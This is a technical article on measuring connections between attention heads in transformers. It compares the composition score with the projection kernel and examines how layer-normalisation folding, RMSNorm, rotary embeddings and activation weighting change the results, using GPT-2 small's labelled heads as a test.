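Weighting all directions equally causes errors opposite to those of the composition score. In the example with one singular value of 10 and 63 of 1, two heads that share only the large direction have a kernel of 1, although this direction accounts for 61% of each head's squared norm. That is well below the average of 5.3 for random subspaces. Two heads that share only the 63 small directions have a kernel of 63.

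The kernel is therefore poorly suited to detecting connections that run through one or two directions, such as those Merullo and colleagues found between inhibition heads and head 9.9. If two heads share one direction exactly and are otherwise randomly oriented, their expected kernel is 6.2 instead of 5.3. That increase is large compared with the standard deviation of 0.11 for random subspaces, but the kernels of trained heads vary much more.

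**Numerical rank.** The subspace includes every direction with a nonzero singular value, and the kernel counts each one in full, even if its singular value is one millionth. A tiny change in the weights can therefore change the kernel by up to 1 while barely changing the composition score. The kernel is only meaningful if the weakest directions are more than numerical noise.

Yamagiwa and colleagues checked this for GPT-2 small. A few singular values were close to zero, but NumPy's standard rank test gave the full rank of 64 for all 576 matrices. The test is lenient because, in single precision, by default it counts any singular value above about one ten-thousandth of the largest.

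They also computed an effective rank, defined differently from the participation ratio. They divided each singular value by the sum of all of them, treated the results as probabilities, and took the exponential of their entropy. The average across heads was fairly close to 64, but some heads had noticeably lower values, especially for W_O. They concluded that the full-rank assumption is reasonably well supported.

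This definition is much less sensitive to a dominant direction than the participation ratio. A matrix with one singular value of 10 and 63 of 1 has an effective rank of 53 by the entropy definition but only 2.6 by the participation ratio. A head can therefore score high on this check even if a few directions carry most of the squared norm. The check also uses the singular values of the separate factors. Rewriting a head with G changes those values, and only the exact rank stays the same.

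The kernel leaves out the writer's W_V, which determines what the writer takes from its input. Two writers with the same W_O therefore have the same kernel with every reader, even if one responds to names and the other to punctuation. For Q-composition, the kernel also leaves out the reader's W_K, so it can't show whether any key matches the part of the query that the writer affects. For V-composition, it leaves out the reader's W_O, which determines what the reader writes. The composition score includes all these matrices.

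*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) describes a measure that keeps the strength of each direction. It represents what a head reads or writes as an ellipsoid, weighted by data, and compares the ellipsoids of different heads with a cosine similarity for matrices. The result is 1 if the ellipsoids coincide and 0 if they lie in entirely separate subspaces. The paper also compares the heads' full OV matrices, because two heads can read from and write to similar subspaces but connect the directions differently, which the projection kernel can't detect.

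One could adapt this idea to a writer and a reader by using WWᵀ for the writer's ellipsoid and RᵀR for the reader's, without the data weighting. The cosine similarity of these two matrices is

score² × √(r_A r_B),

where r_A and r_B are the heads' effective ranks by the participation ratio. This corrects for the low composition scores of heads with many equal singular values, but large singular values still dominate it. Two heads that share only the direction with a singular value of 10 would reach 0.99.

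The composition score is still in use. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) uses the original norm ratio to score connections among attention heads, individual MLP neurons and the embedding matrices of whole models. For two neurons, the choice between the norm ratio and the kernel hardly matters, because each neuron reads from one direction and writes to one. The norm ratio is then the absolute value of a cosine, and the kernel is its square.

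## How layer normalisation and other parts of the architecture change the score

In GPT-2 small, the reader's matrices act on a layer-normalised copy of the residual stream, but the composition score and the projection kernel are both computed as if the matrices acted on the stream directly. Layer normalisation stretches some coordinates of the stream, shrinks others and deletes one direction. A score computed from the weights in the model file leaves out these effects, which changes most of the highest-scoring pairs in GPT-2 small.

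### Folding layer normalisation into the weights

Let x be the residual stream at one position, s the standard deviation of its entries, γ the vector of learned scales in layer normalisation and β the learned shift. Subtracting the mean multiplies x by the matrix C = I − uuᵀ, where u is the unit vector with all entries equal. This removes the part of x along u. Applying the scales multiplies by D_γ, the diagonal matrix with γ on its diagonal. Only the division by s, which differs from token to token, is non-linear, because doubling x also doubles s and leaves the result unchanged.

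The reader's query is therefore

W_Q (D_γ C x / s + β) = (W_Q D_γ C) x / s + W_Q β.

The last term is the same for every token, so it can be added to the head's bias. If W_Q D_γ C then replaces W_Q, layer normalisation no longer has to apply γ and β, and the query stays the same. This is called folding, and it works the same way for W_K and W_V. To fold γ into W_Q, one multiplies each column by its entry of γ and then subtracts each row's mean from that row. Centring the rows first would give a different matrix.

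The writer also has a layer normalisation in front of it, and its γ is folded into the writer's value weights. Layer normalisation then removes the mean of the writer's output before any reader uses it, so C W_O can replace W_O. Both matrices in the score therefore change.

| Matrix in the score | After folding and centring |
|---|---|
| Writer's OV matrix | C W_O W_V D_γ C |
| Reader's QK matrix | C D_γ′ W′_Qᵀ W′_K D_γ′ C |
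| Reader's OV matrix | C W′_O W′_V D_γ′ C |

Here γ belongs to the writer's layer and γ′ to the reader's. The QK matrix contains γ′ twice, once for the query and once for the key. So γ′ affects a K-composition score through the query side as well as the key side, because the query side helps determine how much weight each key direction gets.

If all entries of γ were equal, folding γ would only rescale the matrices and leave the scores unchanged. The random-rotation baseline hardly changes. Both matrices now lie in a 767-dimensional space, so the average squared score is 1/767 instead of 1/768. The spread can change more, because it depends on the effective ranks of the folded matrices.

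### Two examples

Suppose a reader has the single row (1, 1) and a writer's only output direction is (1, 0). Their dot product is 1 and their lengths are √2 and 1, so the score is 0.71. If γ is (0.1, 1), and we ignore the mean for now, the folded row is (0.1, 1), the dot product is 0.1, and the score falls to 0.10. The reader always responded weakly to this writer, but the first score didn't reflect that because it left out γ.

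A small example shows the effect of the mean. Suppose a reader row is (2, 0, 1, 1), a writer writes along (1, 1, 1, 1), and every entry of γ is 1. The dot product is 4 and the lengths are √6 and 2, so the score is 0.82. But the writer adds the same number to every coordinate, and layer normalisation removes that before it reaches the reader. Subtracting the row's mean of 1 gives the centred row (1, −1, 0, 0) and a score of 0. Centring the writer as well would leave nothing of its output and make the score 0/0. A trained head is unlikely to be this extreme.

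With less extreme heads, centring only one side gives a misleading number. Suppose the writer writes along (2, 0, 1, 1), the same vector as the reader's row. The score is 1 before centring and after centring both sides, but 0.58 if we centre only the reader, because the writer's norm still includes the part along (1, 1, 1, 1), which can't reach any reader.

Centring removes only the all-ones direction, one of 768, so it should usually affect the score less than γ, which rescales every coordinate. The exception is a head that writes or reads strongly along the all-ones direction.

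### The division by a per-token scale

If we treat s as a constant, it doesn't affect the score, because dividing the reader's matrix by s divides both the numerator and the denominator by s. *further comments*, a page of notes in the TransformerLens repository, describes this treatment as mostly safe, but less so when the circuit under study contributes a good fraction of the residual stream's norm.

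The composition score doesn't measure how large a writer's output is relative to the whole stream when a reader receives it. Suppose the output has length 3 and the stream has length 5. After layer normalisation's division, the output's length is 60% of the total. If later layers increase the stream's length to 50, a reader further on receives the same output at 6%. The two readers can still have identical scores with this writer. Elhage and colleagues similarly note that the division makes it hard to compare paths that run through different layers of a model.

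The scale s also varies between the positions a reader can attend to. A large s at the current position shrinks all of the reader's attention scores together, which only makes its attention more diffuse, but a large s at an earlier position shrinks only that position's key, so it can change which token gets the most attention.

An attention head can affect a later head without writing anything in the directions the later head reads. If the residual stream has length 4 and the first head adds a vector of length 3 at right angles to it, the total length rises to 5. Layer normalisation then rescales the stream to a fixed length, so everything the later head reads becomes 20% smaller, even though the composition score may be 0. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces* (Menary, Kaski and Freitas, 2024) proves that separate pieces of information interfere in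 this way unless each has a constant length and they are all at right angles to each other.

It is less clear how much this matters in practice. In models trained to add numbers, Menary and colleagues estimated that lengths stay within about 20% of their typical value nine times out of ten. When they changed the lengths by up to 10%, attention jumped to a different token in about 1% of cases. That suggests a small effect, though a language model must keep far more kinds of information apart.

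The same problem comes up when researchers follow up a high score by running the model. They can measure a head's direct effect on the predictions with s held fixed, or recalculate s after changing the head's output. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* compares GPT-2 small with a version that has no layer normalisation, and the two methods give the same result only in that version. The composition score corresponds more closely to holding s fixed.

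### What TransformerLens does to the weights

TransformerLens can do the folding and centring automatically. Its *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* lists five processing options, only two of which can change a composition score.

| Option | Default | Effect on the composition score |
|---|---|---|
| fold_ln | on | folds γ into W_Q, W_K and W_V and centres them |
| center_writing_weights | on | centres W_O |
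| center_unembed | on | none, because it changes only the unembedding |
| fold_value_biases | on | none, because it moves only biases |
| refactor_factored_attn_matrices | off | none, because each head's QK and OV matrices stay the same |

In TransformerLens, `fold_ln` also centres the reading weights after folding, according to the documentation for the *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*. Turning off `center_writing_weights` but keeping `fold_ln` therefore produces the one-sided centring from the example above.

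These defaults apply only after a call to enable_compatibility_mode. In version 2, the standard loading function, HookedTransformer.from_pretrained, processed the weights by default. Version 3, from April 2026, added a new loading function that keeps the original weights, which the TransformerLens migration guide calls the biggest behavioural change. According to Yamagiwa and colleagues, version 4 removed the old loading class in September 2026. A script that switches to the new function can therefore produce different composition scores for the same model without an error message. Published scores are hard to reproduce unless the paper states whether it used folded weights.

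### How much the scores move in GPT-2 small

To measure the effect of folding and centring the weights, Yamagiwa and colleagues listed the 20 highest-scoring pairs of heads for each kind of composition before and after, and counted how many pairs appeared in both lists.

| Composition | Shared pairs, composition score | Shared pairs, projection kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Q | 1 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| K | 4 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
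| V | 11 of 20 | 18 of 20 |

In GPT-2 small, folded and unfolded weights give almost entirely different lists of the head pairs with the strongest Q-composition. After folding, many pairs appear in both the Q- and K-composition lists. These two lists also include pairs from distant layers, which appeared only under V-composition before folding.

The other comparisons cover all 10,296 pairs of heads and all 16 ways of pairing one head's weight type with another's. The correlation between the kernel's values before and after processing was close to 1 for every pairing and averaged 0.989. The composition score's correlation was lower for pairings with query or key weights. The lowest value, 0.546, was for the earlier head's keys and the later head's output weights, a pairing that is not one of the three kinds of composition. Yamagiwa and colleagues also divided the kernel by 64, so that it runs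 from 0 to 1 like the composition score, and compared mean squared errors. The kernel's errors were smaller than the composition score's or about the same.

It is unclear why scores with query and key weights change more than scores with value weights, although all three go through the same folding. This may be partly because the QK matrix contains γ twice and the OV matrix only once. That can't be the whole explanation, because the kernel uses W_Q, W_K and W_V separately and still shows a weaker version of the same pattern.

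Geometry may explain why the kernel is so stable. If γ is unusual in a single coordinate, rescaling that coordinate leaves at least 63 of the 64 dimensions of the reader's subspace unchanged, so the kernel can change by at most 1, however extreme the rescaling. But the composition score can drop from nearly 1 to nearly 0 if that coordinate carries nearly all of the norm of both matrices. A few coordinates with large weights and a small γ could produce the pattern in the table. This is a guess, but anyone with the weights can check it.

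Yamagiwa and colleagues count this sensitivity against the composition score, since the processing doesn't change the model's output. But the folded weights describe the connection better, because the model always applies γ′ to a writer's output before W′_Q. The unfolded score measures an operation that doesn't occur. The large changes are therefore a better reason to fold the weights than to distrust the score. Yamagiwa and colleagues drew their main diagrams for GPT-2 small from the original weights, so some of the composition score's weaknesses in their comparison of the two measures may come from the missing γ.

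### Which changes of basis a normalised model allows

As noted earlier, multiplying the writer's output by an invertible matrix S and the reader's input by S⁻¹ generally changes the score but not the connection between the heads. This counts against the score only if the resulting model is equivalent to the original, and in a model with normalisation it usually isn't.

We change the basis of the whole stream by applying S to everything that writes to it and S⁻¹ to everything that reads from it. The model still computes the same function if it has no normalisation. Layer normalisation divides by the length of the new stream, Sx, so if we ignore mean subtraction, the reader gets a multiple of x/‖Sx‖ instead of x/‖x‖.

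For example, suppose S doubles the second coordinate. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), which both have length 5, become (3, 8) and (4, 6), with lengths of about 8.5 and 7.2. The first token's input is now too small by a factor of 1.7 and the second's by a factor of 1.4, so no fixed correction to the weights works for both.

The model stays the same only if ‖Sx‖ is the same multiple c of ‖x‖ for every x. This requires SᵀS = c²I, so S must be a rotation or reflection times a constant. None of these transformations changes the composition score or the kernel.

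Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024) prove in *SliceGPT* that any such rotation leaves a model's output unchanged if its normalisation only divides by the length. They use this result to compress models, rotating the stream so that they can delete its least important coordinates. Models with full layer normalisation first need the folding and centring described above. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) uses any invertible matrix in its arguments for models without normalisation, but only rotations and reflections for models with it.

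Fewer changes of coordinates preserve the model's output when γ is not folded into the weights. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proves that for such a model with layer normalisation, the only changes that work in general are reordering the coordinates and flipping all their signs together. Flipping the signs of individual coordinates preserves length but moves the all-ones direction. When Sweeney did this to GPT-2, its logits changed by as much as 105.8. Permitted changes in seven other models changed their logits by at most 0.00013.

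But unfolded weights have a different ambiguity. If we multiply one entry of γ and the matching entry of β by 10, and divide the matching column of every matrix that reads the layer norm's output by 10, the model's output stays the same but the unfolded scores change. Folding removes this ambiguity because it keeps only the product of γ and each matrix, where the two changes cancel.

The objection therefore fails for folded and centred weights in a model with normalisation. This modified form of the objection still applies to unfolded weights, and the full objection applies to models without normalisation, such as the altered GPT-2 small. The restriction to rotations also does not imply that a model uses all directions of the residual stream equally.

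### RMSNorm and the position of the normalisation

Many newer models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, use RMSNorm instead of layer normalisation. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) introduced RMSNorm as a version that does not subtract the mean. RMSNorm divides each entry by the root mean square of all the entries and then multiplies by γ.

With RMSNorm, calculating the score requires folding γ but no centring. In the example with (2, 0, 1, 1) and (1, 1, 1, 1), the score of 0.82 would be correct because the reader receives the mean. Centring the weights would delete a direction that the model may use, so TransformerLens users are instructed to switch off centring in the folding function for RMSNorm.

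The recipe also assumes that the normalisation comes just before the reader. TransformerLens lists OLMo 2 and BERT-style models as exceptions. If a model normalises a layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, the γ from that normalisation belongs in the writer's W_O. The normalisation then divides by a number that depends on the combined output of all heads in the writer's layer.

### Rotary position embeddings

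GPT-2 small adds position vectors to the stream, so each head has one QK matrix for all positions. Models with rotary position embeddings instead rotate each query and key by angles that depend on its position. The head dimension splits into pairs of coordinates, and each pair turns at its own speed. When a query and a key meet in a dot product, only the difference between their rotations remains. At a distance of Δ tokens, the QK matrix is therefore

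W_Qᵀ R_Δ W_K,

where R_Δ is the rotation for that distance. V-composition is unaffected, because the values don't rotate. Q- and K-composition have a separate score for every distance.

This can change the score from 1 to 0. Suppose the head dimension is 2, the query uses only the first coordinate, and the first and second rows of W_K are perpendicular unit vectors a and b. If the writer writes only along a, the K-composition score is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle. At 0°, the reader matches its query against a, and the score is 1. At 90°, it matches the query against b, and the score is 0.

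Real heads use both fast-rotating and slow-rotating pairs of dimensions. In the original design, the fastest pair rotates by 57° per token and the slowest by less than a hundredth of a degree. A connection through the slow pairs has nearly the same score at every distance within a few hundred tokens, while a connection through the fast pairs may exist only at certain distances.

The extra computation is small, because only 64 × 64 matrices change. For K-composition, R_Δᵀ W′_Q W′_Qᵀ R_Δ replaces W′_Q W′_Qᵀ in the trace formula, and the norm of the QK matrix changes in the same way. Choosing which distances to use is harder. Ignoring the rotation is the same as scoring a token that attends to itself, which is rarely the case of interest. For a reader that attends to the previous token, Δ = 1 is the obvious choice. An induction head works at many distances, so a range is more informative. If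 the highest score in the range is used, the comparison with chance has to account for that selection.

The projection kernel avoids this problem because the rotation acts inside the head, after W_Q and W_K have read the stream, so the subspaces they read from stay the same. For the same reason, the kernel can't show that two heads interact at some distances but not others.

### Normalised queries and keys

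Some recent models, such as Qwen3 and Gemma 3, also normalise each head's queries and keys. The head divides each query and key by its root mean square, then applies another learned scale. Like γ, this scale can be folded into the QK matrix, but on the output side of W_Q and W_K.

One advantage for the score is that the second division cancels the per-token scale s, which multiplies the whole query or key. A writer can therefore no longer weaken a reader's query or key just by making the stream longer. Menary and colleagues analyse a similar design that also normalises the values, and find that separate pieces of information then only have to be linearly independent.

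But treating the new division as constant is much less safe, because it depends on the length of a vector with perhaps 128 entries, and a single writer can supply a large part of that vector. Suppose the other components give a key of (1, 0). If the writer adds (3, 0), the key becomes (4, 0), which normalises to the same vector as (1, 0), so the writer has no effect. If it adds (0, 3), the key turns by about 72°. The composition score can be the same in both cases. In these models, a high K- or Q-composition score shows that the writer reaches the reader's keys or queries, but it is a poorer guide to how much the writer changes the attention.

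### Shared keys and values

In many models, several query heads share one key matrix and one value matrix to save memory. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 query heads per layer but 4 pairs of key and value matrices, so 7 heads share each pair. Each query head still has its own W_Q and W_O, and therefore its own QK and OV matrices, so the formulas apply unchanged.

The scores within a group are no longer separate evidence. For K-composition, the matrix M = W′_K W_O is the same for all seven readers, and only W′_Q differs. If one writer scores highly with all seven, this may reflect a single match with their shared keys. For K- and V-composition, the kernel gives all seven the same score, because it uses only W′_K or W′_V from the reader. Researchers who rank a pair against others in the same model should therefore count such a group as closer to one comparison than to seven.

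Seven writing heads that share a W_V take the same kind of information from the residual stream but can write it in different directions, so their composition scores with the same reading head can differ widely.

DeepSeek's V2 and V3 models compute the keys and values of all heads from one compressed vector. TransformerLens doesn't offer separate access to the query, key and value inputs for these models, because the compressed keys and values don't split cleanly. Anyone computing a composition score for them first has to decide which of the matrices between the residual stream and the head to count as part of the head.

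## Embeddings and activation statistics as the assumed input

Folding and centring give the matrices the model actually applies, but a score computed from them still treats every input direction as equally common. A researcher can instead assume that the heads receive token embeddings, or measure what they receive while the model runs. The score then reflects more realistic inputs, but it depends on which inputs the researcher chose.

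### A weighted norm and a weighted score

Let x be the vector that a head receives, and let C be its second-moment matrix, the average of x xᵀ. (In the previous section, C stood for the centring matrix.) For any matrix A, the mean squared length of the output is

E‖Ax‖² = trace(A C Aᵀ) = ‖A C^½‖_F²,

where C^½ is the symmetric matrix whose square is C. If C is the identity, this is the ordinary squared Frobenius norm. For V-composition, with reader R and writer W, using the true inputs of the writer gives the score

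‖R W C^½‖_F / (‖R‖_F ‖W C^½‖_F).

The numerator is the typical length of the reader's response to the writer, and ‖W C^½‖_F is the typical length of the writer's output. This weighted score is derived from the definitions and is not a standard measure.

The score weighted by C is the plain score of the pair R and W C^½, so it lies between 0 and 1, does not change when C is multiplied by a constant, and still has a root-mean-square of 1/√d under random rotation of the writer's output. The spread around that value can change, because W C^½ may have a different effective rank from W.

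Suppose the writer is the 2 × 2 identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged, and the reader is diag(0, 1), which keeps only the second coordinate.

| Inputs | C | Score |
|---|---|---|
| equally large along both coordinates | diag(1, 1) | 0.71 |
| mostly along the first | diag(99, 1) | 0.10 |
| mostly along the second | diag(1, 99) | 0.995 |

The weights are the same in all three rows, so a reader with a plain score of 0.71 could receive almost none of the writer's output or nearly all of it.

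The weighting also corrects the earlier error for a writer with one singular value of 10 and 63 of 1, whose inputs are a tenth as large along the dominant direction as along the others. If the inputs are otherwise evenly spread, that direction's share of the writer's weight falls from 61% to 1/64, or 1.6%. When a reader with the same singular values shares only the dominant direction with this writer, the score falls from 0.61 to 0.10.

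### Two inputs for attention scores

Q- and K-composition contribute a number yᵀPx to an attention score, where x is the writer's input and y is the reader's input on the other side of the match. If the two are independent, with second-moment matrices C_x and C_y, the mean square of this number is

trace(C_y P C_x Pᵀ) = ‖C_y^½ P C_x^½‖_F².

For K-composition, the weighted score is therefore

‖C_y^½ W′_QK W_OV C_x^½‖_F / (‖C_y^½ W′_QK‖_F ‖W_OV C_x^½‖_F),

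where y is the stream at the reader's current position. For Q-composition, (W′_QK)ᵀ replaces W′_QK, and y is the stream at the attended position.

The trace formulas for small matrices still work, with W_V C_x W_Vᵀ replacing W_V W_Vᵀ and, for K-composition, W′_Q C_y W′_Qᵀ replacing W′_Q W′_Qᵀ. These are still 64 × 64 matrices. In GPT-2 small, computing each one takes about 41 million multiplications, but only once per head. If the weights already contain γ, C has to come from the normalised stream before γ is applied, or the scale would count twice.

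### Folding in the embedding matrix

The model file contains one natural set of inputs, the token embedding matrix W_E. It has one column for each of the n tokens in the vocabulary. If the writer receives the embedding of a token drawn at random, with every token equally likely, then C = W_E W_Eᵀ/n and

‖A C^½‖_F² = ‖A W_E‖_F²/n.

The factor n cancels in the score, so multiplying the writer's OV matrix by W_E before taking norms gives the weighted score with C = W_E W_Eᵀ. C is only 768 × 768, so the computation doesn't need to handle all 50,000 or so columns of W_E.

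Attention scores need W_E on both sides. Elhage and colleagues write the first layer's QK circuit as W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E, a table with a row and a column for every token. The corresponding table for K-composition is

W_Eᵀ W′_QK W_OV W_E.

If the writer is a previous-token head, the entry for tokens a and b is what the pair adds to the attention score when the current token is a and the attended position comes just after b. In the "Marie Curie" example, both tokens are "Marie".

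An induction head needs large entries on the diagonal, where a and b are the same, but only about one entry in 50,000 is there. Even if the diagonal entries were ten times as large as the others, they would make up only about 0.2% of the squared norm. The embedding-weighted score can show that a previous-token head strongly affects an induction head's keys, but it can hardly show that the two heads match identical tokens.

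Two published measures that include the embeddings test for such matches directly instead of using a norm ratio. Olsson and colleagues take the trace of this table, which is the sum of its diagonal, and weight each earlier head by how much it attends to the previous token. In their small attention-only models, the result correlates well with the attention part of their behavioural test for induction heads. *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* uses a "token matching ratio", which tests whether the identical token produces the strongest attention in the second layer through the same product of matrices. Both measures are well suited to induction heads, but they would largely miss a connection that makes verbs attend to their subjects, because its large entries would be off the diagonal. The norm includes those entries.

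### How the mean embedding can dominate

The matrix C is the sum of μμᵀ, where μ is the mean input, and the covariance matrix, which describes variation around the mean. If all embeddings share a large common component, μμᵀ can outweigh the covariance matrix.

Suppose half of the tokens have the embedding (3, 1) and half have (3, −1). Then C = diag(9, 1). If the writer is again the identity, a reader that responds only to the first coordinate scores 0.95 and one that responds only to the second scores 0.32, although the first coordinate is 3 for every token and the second carries all the information about which token it was. Subtracting the mean before computing C gives diag(0, 1), and the scores become 0 and 1.

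Whether to subtract the mean depends on where the input enters the reader.

- On the key side, one should subtract it, because softmax cancels any constant there.
- On the query side, a constant can make the reader prefer certain keys, but it does so equally at every position, like a bias. Keeping the mean includes this effect in the score, and removing it limits the score to what varies between positions.
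- In the values, a constant adds the same vector to the reader's output everywhere, because attention weights add up to one. It too acts like a bias and carries no information about the text.

*Inherent Trade-offs when Enforcing Correct Data Symmetries in Multi-head Self-attention* (2026) uses a norm that subtracts the mean on the key side only. For a matrix M that turns a query token and a key token into an attention score, it takes the variance of the score over key tokens and averages this over query tokens:

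‖M‖² = trace(C M Cov Mᵀ),

where C contains the mean and Cov is the covariance matrix. (The paper's explicit formula has the mean on the other side of M, which gives the variance over query tokens instead and doesn't fit its description.) The paper needs this norm for a different purpose, to measure how far the last attention layer of a network respects the symmetries of its data. Its reason applies equally to composition scores: training has no reason to shape the layer's weights along directions that its inputs never use.

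Attention can make the mean even more dominant, because the writer receives an average over the positions it attends to, and averaging reduces variation without changing the mean. If the writer attends equally to ten independent tokens with the embeddings above, C changes from diag(9, 1) to diag(9, 0.1), and the mean's share rises from 90% to 99%. Tokens in real text are not independent, so the effect will usually be weaker, but an uncentred score computed from single tokens will still overstate how much token-specific information a head with diffuse attention passes to later heads.

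### Rare tokens and long embeddings

W_E W_Eᵀ counts every token in the vocabulary once, so a fragment that hardly ever occurs in text has as much influence as the comma. For a more realistic average, one can weight each token by its frequency f_t:

C = Σ_t f_t e_t e_tᵀ,

where e_t is the token's embedding. This requires word counts from some body of text but no run of the model.

Weighting tokens by frequency instead of counting each one once can change the score a lot. For example, a vocabulary of 100 tokens might have one common token that makes up half of all text and has the embedding (1, 0), and 99 rare tokens that make up the other half and have the embedding (0, 1). Counting each token once makes C proportional to diag(1, 99), and the score for the reader diag(0, 1) is 0.995. Weighting by frequency makes C proportional to the identity, and the score drops to 0.71.

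Embedding length also matters, because a token with an embedding twice as long counts four times as much. Yamagiwa and colleagues faced a similar problem when they labelled each head with the vocabulary tokens most strongly associated with its weights. They subtracted the mean from the unembedding vectors, which are the same as the embeddings in GPT-2 small, and then scaled each result to length 1. Scaling reduced the influence of less interpretable tokens, and subtracting the mean first preserved statistical properties related to how likely the model is to generate a token. They did this only to label heads, not to compute composition scores. One could take the same steps before computing C, but they would also remove real differences in length that layer normalisation might leave in place.

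Frequency weighting is not ideal for every head. The most common tokens are punctuation and words such as "the", which a head that attends mostly to names rarely moves. The right weight for a token is the attention the writing head gives it, which can only be measured by running the model.

### From embeddings to activations

Embeddings describe the first layer's input well. Elhage and colleagues note that the first layer normalisation can even be applied to every embedding in advance, including the division that folding leaves out. This works in their models because they keep position information out of the residual stream. GPT-2 small adds position embeddings to the stream, so the scale s also depends on position. *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2* therefore writes the first layer's attention scores with both token and position embeddings on the query and key sides.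 A score that uses W_E alone leaves out everything that depends on position.

Embeddings describe a head's input less accurately as depth increases. Previous-token head 4.11 reads a stream to which 48 heads and 4 MLPs have already added their outputs, some of which may lie in directions that embeddings hardly use. The inhibition heads, for example, depend on a signal from head 3.0 that a name has occurred before. A single token's embedding carries no information about whether the token is a repeat, so weighting by W_E could give the inhibition heads' most important input almost no weight. For such heads, the embedding-weighted score may be less accurate than the plain one.

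Measured activations solve this problem. One runs the model on a sample of text, records the writer's averaged input at each position, and computes C from these vectors. C then accounts for the outputs of earlier layers, the division by s, and the writer's actual attention. It also accounts for a pattern Elhage and colleagues describe, in which heads sometimes attend to a default token with a small value vector when no token matches. The writer contributes little in those cases, which statistics for typical tokens would not reflect.

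This makes the score depend on the sample as well as the weights. Prose and program code can give different rankings, and a connection that the sample never uses gets a low weight, so the score loses the main advantage of a method based on weights alone. The sample also has to be large. With 500 positions, C has a rank of at most 500, so at least 268 of the 768 input directions get a weight of exactly zero, even if the model uses them in other text.

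Activations also make it possible to ask how much of a reader's total input comes from one writer, which the plain score can't answer. If C_r is the second-moment matrix of everything the reader receives, the ratio

‖R W C^½‖_F / ‖R C_r^½‖_F

compares the reader's typical response to the writer with its typical response to the whole stream. It can exceed 1 if other components cancel the writer's output.

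A large contribution measured on real text does not prove that two heads cooperate on a particular task. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) ranks the earlier heads that each head in GPT-2 small composes with on sentences like the one about Mary and John. When the ranking included the first layer, two of that layer's duplicate-token heads, 0.1 and 0.10, were almost always at the top. But these heads write at every position, and the same pattern appeared in control sentences, so the paper does not count it as evidence that they help with the task.

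### Weighted comparisons of OV matrices

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* applies activation weighting to the related question of whether heads in the same layer read from and write to similar subspaces. It studies a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, a residual stream of 768 dimensions and a head dimension of 128.

The unweighted measure describes what a head reads by W_OVᵀ W_OV and what it writes by W_OV W_OVᵀ. For two heads with matrices M_a and M_b of either kind, the Frobenius cosine similarity is

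⟨M_a, M_b⟩ / (‖M_a‖_F ‖M_b‖_F),

where ⟨M_a, M_b⟩ is the sum of the products of corresponding entries. The data-weighted version first subtracts the mean from a sample of activations and finds their principal axes, the perpendicular directions along which they vary most. It then replaces W_OV by W_OV Z S, where the columns of Z are the principal axes and the diagonal matrix S contains the amount of variation along each. Apart from a rotation and a constant factor, this is W_OV Cov^½, so it is the weighting described above with the mean removed.

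Overlap along an axis where the activations never vary therefore doesn't contribute to the similarity. The sample can also be limited to certain tokens. The paper splits weight matrices into rank-1 pieces that each matter only for some tokens, and computes the similarity using only the tokens where one particular piece of the key weights matters. Two heads can then be similar for punctuation, for example, and different for other text.

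The paper used this measure on five heads in one layer that all attend, at least weakly, to the previous token. The subspaces they read from were about as similar as for random matrices or slightly less so, and the subspaces they wrote to were about as similar or slightly more so. The paper calls these effects very weak. For attention to earlier punctuation and line breaks, the heads again read from fairly different subspaces but wrote to somewhat more similar ones than chance predicts. Both comparisons use the weighted measure, so they don't show how much the weighting changed the results.

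The random baseline makes the results for reading harder to interpret. In the unweighted case, the paper derives an expected similarity of 128/(768 + 128 + 1), or 0.143, for random matrices with independent normal entries, and a simulation of 1,000 pairs gives the same value. Under random rotation, the expected similarity is

√(r_a r_b)/d,

where r_a and r_b are the effective ranks. The random matrices have an effective rank of about 110, which gives 0.143 again. If two trained heads had an effective rank of 60, chance alone would give only 0.078. A similarity of 0.12 would then be below the paper's baseline but about one and a half times what chance predicts for those heads.

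There is no simple formula for the weighted measure, so the paper runs simulations with random matrices multiplied by Z S. This weighting accounts for the uneven spread of the activations, which would otherwise make unrelated heads look similar. But the random matrices still have fairly even singular values before the weighting, so the same problem remains. Randomly rotating the real heads' matrices before applying Z S would avoid it.

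## How well the scores find heads known to work together

The theoretical arguments for the measures described so far don't establish that high values go to heads that work together in a trained model. Yamagiwa and colleagues checked this by comparing the composition score, the projection kernel and three other measures on heads whose roles were already known. They used a small attention-only model and three language models with fewer than a billion parameters.

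### Previous-token and induction heads in a two-layer model

The attention-only model comes from the TransformerLens library and has two layers with eight heads each. Yamagiwa and colleagues looked at the two first-layer heads that attend most to the previous token and the two second-layer heads that behave most like induction heads. The 2021 account of induction predicts K-composition between these heads. For each measure, they subtracted the average value for 64 pairs of random matrices, set negative results to zero, and divided by the largest value.

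The projection kernel for K-composition was large for exactly two pairs of heads, each made up of one of the two previous-token heads and the stronger induction head. The composition score was large for one of these pairs and small for the other, and it was relatively larger for many other pairs.

Yamagiwa and colleagues conclude that the kernel captures the relationship more clearly. That conclusion is right only if both previous-token heads really supply the induction head's keys. A head can attend to the previous token and write something that the induction head doesn't use, in which case the low composition score would be correct. One could test this by removing each previous-token head in turn and measuring how much the induction head's attention changes. The weaker induction head's kernel with both previous-token heads was small, so either it gets its keys in another way or the kernel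 misses the connection.

### The labelled heads in GPT-2 small

The larger test uses the indirect-object task, in which a model completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the repeated one in 99.3% of 100,000 sentences.

Yamagiwa and colleagues label 36 of the model's 144 heads:

| Type of head | Number |
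|---|---|
| Previous-token | 10 |
| Backup mover (takes over when researchers disable the mover heads) | 8 |
| Induction | 6 |
| Inhibition | 4 |
| Duplicate-token | 3 |
| Mover | 3 |
| Negative mover (lowers the probability of the name it attends to) | 2 |

Twelve of these heads are not on Wang and colleagues' list. Yamagiwa and colleagues added them based on their attention patterns on random token sequences that repeat once, so there is no direct evidence that they help with the indirect-object task. Some also fit their label only loosely. Head 4.11 gives 99% of its attention to the previous token on these sequences, but head 3.6, which has the same label, gives only 33%.

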